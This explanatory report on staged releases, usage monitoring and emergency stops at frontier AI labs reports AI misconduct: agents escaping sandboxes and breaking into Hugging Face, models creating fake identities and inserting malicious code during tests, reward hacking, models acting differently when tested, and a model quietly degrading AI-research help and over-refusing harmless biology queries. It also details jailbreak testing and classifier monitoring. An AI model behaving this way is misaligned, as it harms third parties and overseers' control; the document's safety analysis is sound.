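# Staged releases, continuous monitoring and emergency stops at frontier AI labs

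## What a developer controls after a model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and sell access to them. They use three main practices to limit the harm a released model can do. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to successively larger groups and decides before each expansion whether to continue. In continuous monitoring, software and staff watch what people ask of the model and what it does. An emergency stop is an urgent halt to a model's use, testing or training, decided by the developer or ordered by a government.

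Staged releases, continuous monitoring and emergency stops all depend on the developer still holding the model. People who use OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude never receive a copy of the model. They send text to machines that run it and get text back. Most of a developer's power over a released model comes from this arrangement.

### From weights to answers

A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of learned numbers. Running the trained model is called inference. Servers use the weights to compute a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, pick one, and repeat until the answer is complete. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's engineering account of faults in August and September 2025, describes the scale at which the company does this. Each model is too large for a single chip, so Anthropic spreads it over tens of chips or more. It runs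 copies on three kinds of hardware, and routing software decides which servers handle each request.

The developer controls several layers between a model's weights and its users. The outermost is the interface, which is either an app or an API (application programming interface) that lets a customer's own software send requests. Requests normally come from an account, which identifies the customer and has limits on use. The developer usually adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's words. Classifiers, which are separate models, score prompts and answers as harmful or harmless and can block them. Changing these layers can turn one set of weights into different products. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), described Mythos as the same model without Fable's safety classifiers.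 Fable went on general sale, but only a small group of approved customers got Mythos.

Everything outside the weights is ordinary software and settings. A developer can close an account, lower a usage limit, tighten a classifier or rewrite the system prompt within minutes of deciding to. Replacing the model takes longer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff concluded on a Sunday that something was wrong and changed the system prompt that night, which removed much of the effect. On Monday they began to restore the earlier version in full, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

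Changing what a model has learned takes even longer because it requires more training, and building a new base model takes months. A developer also cannot take back answers that users already have, or quickly end the reliance of customers who have built their own products on the model.

### Other companies' clouds

Many businesses buy access to a model through a cloud provider they already use, which leaves the developer with less control. Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service, offers models from many developers. AWS's *Data protection* says that after a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software into accounts that only AWS owns and operates. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts and answers.

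Fixes can take longer to reach models offered through other companies' cloud platforms. One of the 2025 faults at Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and had it running on its own platforms and Google's cloud by 16 September. The rollout to Amazon Bedrock was still incomplete when Anthropic published its account of the fault.

To withdraw a model that runs on another company's machines, a developer has to ask that company to revoke access. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after a US government directive told it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic had to ask Amazon to revoke access to the copies on Amazon's machines. Reuters, in *Anthropic Has Asked Us To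 Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*, reported AWS's statement that the request covered all users in all regions.

Monitoring is harder to arrange because it needs data that cloud customers expect to keep private. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some misuse shows up only across many requests, so a filter that judges one request at a time will miss it. Anthropic therefore requires that prompts and answers for its most capable models be kept for 30 days by default, on every cloud. At Fable 5's launch, this meant that customers' data would leave Amazon's systems. The trade publication InfoQ (2026) called this a break with every earlier model on Amazon's Bedrock service, and noted that Bedrock had passed customers' legal and procurement reviews because of the earlier guarantee that data would stay in Amazon's systems.

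By November 2026 the arrangement had changed. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS itself stores the traffic for Fable 5 and its successors for up to 30 days, AWS staff may review it, and none of it goes to Anthropic. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply, but only Amazon's staff can check the stored traffic for patterns of misuse that emerge slowly. For OpenAI's hosted models, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for keeping only the traffic that classifiers have flagged.

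### Open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update but not the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A host can stop offering the file, which makes the model harder to find, but existing copies still work.

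A developer that releases a model's weights also loses control of the safeguards around the model, since anyone running a copy can leave out the classifiers. Safety training inside the weights is a little more durable, but users can remove it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered in this way. Even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken the safeguards. The developer of a hosted model can fix it for everyone, but a corrected open-weight model helps only those who choose to install it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

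Releasing a model's weights also has real benefits. Independent researchers can examine the model directly, hospitals or banks can run it without sending data elsewhere, and defenders against cyberattacks can adapt it to their own systems. Tse and colleagues also point out that the largest open models need so much computing power that mostly well-resourced groups could misuse them. But they accept that an open release can't be undone, while a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later. They conclude that developers should set more cautious limits before an open release. Casper and colleagues suggest a period of partial access first, while the developer can still change its mind.

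Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by six to twelve months. If that is right, withholding a dangerous ability from a hosted model may only delay its spread by about that long, until an open-weight model has a similar ability with no controls.

### Why some dangers appear only after release

Developers need monitoring and emergency stops because they can't find every danger before release. One reason is that tests cover far fewer requests than the public will make. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests. A test of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of finding one, while a billion public requests will produce about a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to close this gap by estimating how likely each test prompt was to produce the bad behaviour. The highest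 likelihood in a sample rises predictably as the sample grows, and they could use that trend to forecast failures at up to a thousand times the number of prompts they had tested.

Test prompts also differ from real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) name three weaknesses of the usual tests: they cover too few uses, they lean towards prompts chosen because they cause trouble, and models can often detect that they are being tested and behave differently. The researchers instead take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and count the misbehaviour. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by half or more after release, the method had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

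Some of the forecasts were still far off. For "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning reward in training by a shortcut the designers did not intend), the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. The age of the conversations mattered less. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation, but it also means that the forecasts are weakest when the model uses tools.

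A model can become more capable after release without any change to its weights. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods such as better prompting, access to tools, and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan and work through many steps. Most of these methods raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Anyone with access to a model can invent such a method. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that raises the number of prompts a customer may send per hour. Agents (models that use tools and take many steps with little supervision) had previously stalled after a few minutes of each hour. With the higher limit they run without a break, and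 somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The scenario illustrates how a change that looks commercial can invalidate a safety assessment. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggests a fresh risk assessment when a model gains new tools.

### Frameworks, thresholds and internal use

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, or a halt. In the basic design described in the UK government's paper, a developer assesses the risks, sets limits in advance, commits to specific protections at each limit, and is ready to pause if those protections are not in place. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and revised it in February 2026. Several other developers have frameworks, but they differ in the risks they cover and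 in what must happen when a model reaches a limit.

Those limits are usually capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires new safeguards or a pause. Ideally, a threshold is specific enough that two observers with the same evidence would agree on whether a model had crossed it. The UK government doubted that tests could be that reliable yet, and recommended lower warning levels so that a fast-improving model would not overshoot the threshold. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule uses a capability threshold, and between June and November 2026 the company itself designated six models as capable enough to need the rule. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no established way to check a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before a release.

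Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model in its own work, whether or not it releases the model publicly. The same report finds that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, so a new danger may affect a lab's own staff and computers first. The UK government warned in 2023 that a model could cause harm through internal use or theft before it had any customers. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped their intended controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios connects the incident to OpenAI's later overhaul of its emergency response in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

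### How the three practices depend on one another

For a fault that does a little harm each time it occurs, the total harm is roughly the number of requests per day, times the failure rate, times the number of days until somebody stops it. A small first stage of release reduces the number of daily requests, while monitoring and a quick stop reduce the number of days. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) argues that the power to restrict a model is of little use without continuous logging and a decision in advance about what would justify a restriction.

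The GPT-4o episode shows what happens when one part is weak. OpenAI first tried the new model with a limited number of users, who liked it. The trial was small enough to limit harm, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI found the problem through monitoring within two days of the full release, but by then everybody had the update.

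Anthropic's routing fault followed the same pattern more slowly. From 5 August 2025 it affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, and staff could not distinguish the resulting complaints from the usual ones. On 29 August an unrelated change sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. The fault's more than three weeks at a low level had given no protection because no one had recognised the problem, partly because Anthropic's privacy rules restricted engineers' access to users' conversations.

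These were faults of quality and tone, and the harm built up over many conversations. But some dangers come from a single answer, such as one that gives someone a workable weapon design. Monitoring finds that answer too late, and an emergency stop only prevents later users from getting one like it. For those cases the developer has to rely on filters and on its choice of who gets access.

### Practice, commitment and law

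There is an important difference between what a developer does by choice, what it has promised to do, and what it must do. OpenAI's small user trials are a voluntary practice, which the company could drop at any time without telling anyone. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also publicly committed to blocking a launch over behavioural problems even when the user trials looked good. Outsiders can compare that commitment with what OpenAI does later, but OpenAI can also rewrite it, as Anthropic has rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy. The practices on the UK government's 2023 list are also voluntary, since the list expressly required nothing.

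Contracts give a developer more control, but only over the parties to them. For example, a Bedrock customer who refuses data retention generally cannot use Fable 5. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to state in their agreements that they have the right to restrict a model, so that customers accept this possibility in advance.

On 23 July 2026, Congressman Ted Lieu's office announced the AI Kill Switch Act in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would legally require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the means to slow or shut them down. Governments can sometimes act without a new statute. The directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June relied on export controls, a much older power.

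## Staged release: widening access step by step

A staged release can have as many as five steps. The lab's own staff use the model first, followed by outside testers, a few vetted partners, a larger group of verified users, and finally the public. Labs sometimes skip a step or run two at once, and they usually change the safeguards as the audience grows.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI made the practice well known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early model that wrote fluent text. The company worried about misuse, so it published a small version in February, a medium one in May, a large one in August and the full model in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that the gaps between releases gave it time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, a finding by one of its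 research partners or malicious use of the version already in circulation could have changed its plan to publish the full model.

OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that by November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also conceded that determined people could build such models without its help. Several researchers had already reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, thought the delay did little good because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, similarly told MIT Technology Review that he expected researchers to need many precedents for handling high-stakes work, and that he thought OpenAI would have to create some.

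OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, each a different size of model. Anyone could download the models, so OpenAI could not withdraw one after releasing it. Most staged releases in 2026 are of hosted models, and their stages differ in who may use the model and with which safeguards.

### Inside the lab

Staff use a new model for real work as well as tests. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release Model 2. Anthropic replied that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory models that it does not intend to release.

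At this stage a lab wants to find out what the model can do, whether it crosses a capability threshold, and how it behaves when it works alone. An important protection is the sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep an agent away from other systems, but sandboxes sometimes fail. The break-in at Hugging Face began in OpenAI's testing, and Anthropic and Meta have reported similar escapes, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The lab itself normally decides whether the model moves to the next stage.

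### Outside testers

Outside testers include government institutes, security firms and people who earn rewards for finding flaws. In the United States, the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By May 2026, CAISI had voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

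Under the newest agreements, developers may give CAISI models with weakened safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers need these versions because they cannot see what a model can do when it refuses to answer. If a filter blocks every question about hacking, for example, a tester cannot tell how much damage the model could do if someone got past it.

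Other tests target the safeguards. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic and its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many requests. An outside bounty programme found none in more than 1,000 hours. Another partner sent harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did make progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first test.

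Anthropic released the model anyway. It thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make the remaining ones take so much time and so many resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. The outside tests therefore informed the decision but didn't settle it, and Anthropic relied on its monitoring to catch what the testers had missed.

Testing can also cause problems. Axios reported that the UK institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. Among other things, the models tried to create fake online identities and put malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 took most of these actions.

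### Vetted partners and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because it feared what the model could do to computer security. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the model could find tens of thousands of vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use), many of which would have escaped the best human specialists. He said that, unlike earlier models, it could also write exploits, the code that uses those flaws to carry out an attack.

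Anthropic offered the model to a group of organisations under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

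The partners' main job was to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model. A stage like this provides time as well as information. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. By then the bottleneck was checking, reporting and repairing the flaws. This limits the value of the head start, because attackers can still exploit flaws that partners have found but not yet repaired.

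On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Within about a week it launched Fable 5 and called the new safeguards robust enough for general release. It had worked on them for months, so they may have been nearly ready on 2 June. But Anthropic had stated its condition only in words, as safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse, so it is hard for an outsider to tell what changed in that week.

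### Trusted access

A trusted access programme lets people apply for a stronger or less restricted model than the public gets. It can admit far more users than an invitation-only partnership. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. At first it verified individuals' identities automatically and made limited arrangements with organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It later added more tiers and a model trained to refuse security work less often.

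By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access, described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive and did not expect to be much more capable.

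OpenAI illustrates the levels with a published software flaw. When a user asks for a working exploit, standard GPT-5.5 refuses and offers something safer, such as a tool that checks whether a system has the flaw. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refuses if the defender then asks it to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber accepts that request and builds a tool for attacking live targets.

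Whether the last request is legitimate depends on facts outside the conversation. Someone hired to test a company's website by attacking it could type the same words as a criminal. OpenAI accepts that wider access depends on greater confidence about who the user is, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. It therefore combines the most permissive model with stronger identity checks, limits on approved uses and monitoring for misuse. Since a stolen account would give a thief the same privileges, from 1 June OpenAI also required individuals with the most permissive access to use login methods that resist phishing. Even verified defenders using GPT-5.5 cannot get help with stealing credentials or deploying malware.

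OpenAI expects to broaden access as these checks improve, and it uses partners' feedback to decide where the checks need tightening. It has given no figure, such as a maximum rate of misuse, that would trigger the next expansion.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic gave one model a general release as Fable 5 and a restricted release as Mythos 5 at the same time. The public got Fable 5 with all the safeguards, while existing Glasswing partners could move to Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards. When one of Fable's classifiers detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The same happens with suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one.

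According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable was effectively as capable as Mythos. The public therefore got most of the model's abilities at once, and Anthropic held back only the most dangerous subjects for a further stage. Access could also depend on a user's field, as well as on how far Anthropic trusted them. Anthropic planned a programme to give selected biologists Fable without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones still in place.

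The restrictions hindered people with legitimate work in the blocked subjects. Anthropic admitted that it had made the classifiers stricter than it would have liked in order to release the model sooner. Most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, went to the weaker model. Fable also gave worse help with some AI research without telling the user, which the policy analyst Dean Ball called "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*. Anthropic soon changed this so that users would know when the model refused such a request or passed it to a weaker one.

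A restricted stage does not always lead to a general release. Anthropic's next restricted model, Mythos 5.1, again went only to a small set of vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Access can also be staged for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for about two weeks, then charge extra for the model until the company had enough computing capacity to meet demand.

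### The GPT-5.6 preview and the June executive order

In June 2026 the US government began to influence who got new models and when. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of advanced models.

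The review has three parts. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its hacking abilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Finally, the developer and the government together choose which partners get early access. Because this vetted-partner stage comes after the 30 days, the public may wait considerably longer. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

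OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready before the review existed. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked the company to limit the model to a small, government-approved group. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI began a preview for around 20 companies, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

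Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's own, milder description, in which the company shared names and the government gave feedback.

OpenAI had its own reasons for caution. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, found flaws and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "Critical" cyber threshold in its safety framework. But *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) acknowledges that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gives this uncertainty as a reason for a phased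 release.

OpenAI still objected to the process, arguing that government-controlled access should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It said it had agreed because a short preview looked like the fastest route to a wide release. General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The article does not specify the changes, so it gives little evidence of how much the review improved safety.

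Critics questioned whether the arrangement was voluntary. Roytburg and Nolan report that Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab described the government's recent interventions as "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Other critics noted that the system had no published criteria and no appeal. OpenAI called its participation voluntary, and the June order supports this. But two weeks earlier the government had forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. On the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited return of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). A company in OpenAI's position had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it.

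### How much a clean preview proves

A preview with no serious failures is reassuring, but some risk remains, and a simple calculation shows how much. The numbers here are hypothetical.

Suppose that partners give a model n independent tasks, and that each task has the same unknown probability p of a serious failure. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean preview would happen only 5% of the time:

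(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

With 100,000 clean tasks, the bound is 3 failures per 100,000 tasks. If the public then gives the model 10 million tasks a day, the preview results are consistent with up to 300 failures a day. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but the preview cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million clean tasks, or 1.5 million from each of twenty partners.

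The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If reviewers catch only half of them, the bound doubles to 600 a day.

It is also generous to assume that the tasks are independent, because each partner might run 5,000 very similar tasks on its own software. In the extreme case, where each partner's tasks all succeed or fail together, the preview contains only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 14%.

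A more serious problem is that partners differ from the public. The bound covers only the kinds of task that partners tried. Suppose 1% of public tasks are of a kind no partner would attempt, and the model fails on one in a hundred of them. That makes 1,000 failures a day, and no number of clean preview tasks would have revealed them. Attackers make this worse because they search for failures and repeat whatever works. A lab vets its partners to keep such people out, so the preview includes almost none of the behaviour that worries the lab most. Paid testers who imitate attackers fill part of this gap, but they try only the attacks they think of.

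Vetted partners are much better at showing whether safeguards get in the way of honest work, because they use the model for such work. OpenAI said it ran the GPT-5.6 preview partly to learn whether legitimate users could reliably finish their normal tasks, as well as whether the safeguards constrained misuse. It also acknowledged that no evaluation can represent every real-world workflow, and kept a rapid-response process for jailbreaks discovered later.

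### Unpublished conditions for the next stage

The labs tell the public much more about who has access at each stage than about what would end the stage. Neither Anthropic's condition for releasing Mythos-level abilities nor OpenAI's condition for widening trusted access includes a numerical threshold. The government's threshold for a covered model may stay secret, since the June order makes the test classified.

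The federal review that grew out of the order is also largely secret. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that officials discussed the draft on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the public could not see which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to regulating such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules.

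Some details can reasonably stay private. A published hacking test could show adversaries what the government considers possible, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. OpenAI's point about the limits of benchmarks is also a reason not to treat any single score as permission to release. But a lab can still publish minimum conditions, such as how long a preview must last, how many tasks it must include and which findings would stop the next stage. OpenAI named at least two such findings for GPT-2 in 2019.

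### Pressure from rivals

A lab that delays a release may lose customers to a competitor that releases sooner. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. If so, holding a model back gives defenders only a limited time to prepare. The lab also has a reason to hurry, because the commercial value of having the best model will be temporary too.

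The same pressure can loosen safeguards after release. In September, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic was trying to ease some restrictions on Mythos and Fable after customers complained about refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic may have been responding to commercial pressure, or correcting overly strict filters, as it had promised at launch. Determining which would require figures for how much misuse the filters missed before and after the change.

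Competition does not always lead labs to release models faster. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI was already preparing a similar restricted release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August over cyber risks, while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report.

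### Who gets the early benefits

Whoever chooses the members of an early stage also decides whose software becomes safer first and which businesses get the better tool. OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* says the preview was open only to selected organisations that already had an OpenAI account representative. That condition favours large customers. Project Glasswing's launch partners included some of the world's richest technology companies.

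Anthropic can defend its choice by arguing that repairing software 100 million people depend on protects all of them, whoever owns it. It has also given money to open-source groups and sells a security tool based on its public models. OpenAI gives maintainers of selected open-source projects conditional access to its own security tool. Still, Glasswing had about 200 members after the June expansion, while Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

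The federal review could widen the gap between large and small developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that mostly big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely been left out. Some smaller companies did attend the August meeting, according to Forlini's sources. But a developer that was not there cannot tell whether its next model will qualify for review, so it cannot plan the release accordingly.

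### Models that never leave the lab

Internal use is the first stage, and for some models it may be the only one. Anthropic, for example, had no plans to release Model 2, although its staff used it heavily. A lab could do the same with a model it considered too dangerous for the public.

Keeping a model inside the lab prevents customers and criminals from misusing it through the public service. It does not protect against an agent that escapes its sandbox, and the lab may give the model more freedom and computing power than any customer would. The lab would also keep all the benefits, including faster research on the next model, while outsiders might have no chance to test it. The June order would not necessarily give the government access either, because it counts the 30 days of access back from a planned release to partners, and a model kept inside the lab has no release date.

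## Monitoring how customers use a model

When it released Fable 5, Anthropic relied on several checks to monitor conversations. Fast, cheap software checks every conversation, and the few it flags go through slower, more expensive checks, ending with human investigators.

### One conversation, from first check to account ban

A vaccine researcher and a would-be bioterrorist could use the same words to ask why a laboratory experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. OpenAI restricts help with such experiments but can allow some of it for vetted users, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026.

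The first check can use the model's activations, the large set of intermediate numbers it produces while writing each token (a word or word fragment). A probe multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a harm score. The servers have already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put the figure at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on one mid-sized open model, compared with about 8 billion for running a small separate model. Anthropic's probe averages its score over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

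If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier, a separate language model that reads the user's words together with the answer so far. In Anthropic's system, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. These checks run while the model is still writing, so a flag halfway through stops the rest of the answer, but the user keeps the text already shown. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI partly addresses this by pausing the answer when the activations suggest that harmful text is coming. The system then runs a separate check and either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

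An honest user who is blocked loses one answer, or on Fable 5 gets a somewhat worse one from the weaker Opus 4.8. Developers can therefore let software make this decision alone. Wrongly closing an account does much more damage, so they need more evidence before doing it. OpenAI sends accounts that reach a set level of risk to a deeper automated review, and in some cases to a person. This review covers the account's behaviour over time. One question about a failed virus experiment is weak evidence of misuse, but repeated attempts to get the same help after refusals are stronger evidence.

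Instead of banning a user, OpenAI can monitor the account more closely, apply stricter filters, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or remove access to the most advanced biology or cyber abilities. Many business customers run apps with thousands of users, and OpenAI lets these customers attach an identifier to each person's requests. It can then cut off one person without shutting down the whole app.

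The slowest step is to investigate activity across many accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that gets its leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators work out what the person was doing and, if there is enough evidence, who they are. The team bans the accounts involved and uses what it learned to improve the safeguards. This may be the only step that could connect the virus question with a suspicious request from a different account the week before.

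### Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic published its first design, which used two classifiers, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One checked the user's prompt and the other checked the model's answer as it appeared. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. For instance, the model should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new training examples.

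Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but the model refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and needed 23.7% more computing power. A public bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

A weakness of the 2025 design was that neither classifier compared the answer with the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that reads both. This made serious failures about half as common, but used 50% more compute than the pair. They then reduced the compute, first by putting a smaller classifier in front of the large one, and then by replacing the smaller classifier with a probe. The table compares the four systems, including the researchers' rebuilt version of the 2025 design. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got useful answers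 to at least six of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted as useful if it was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
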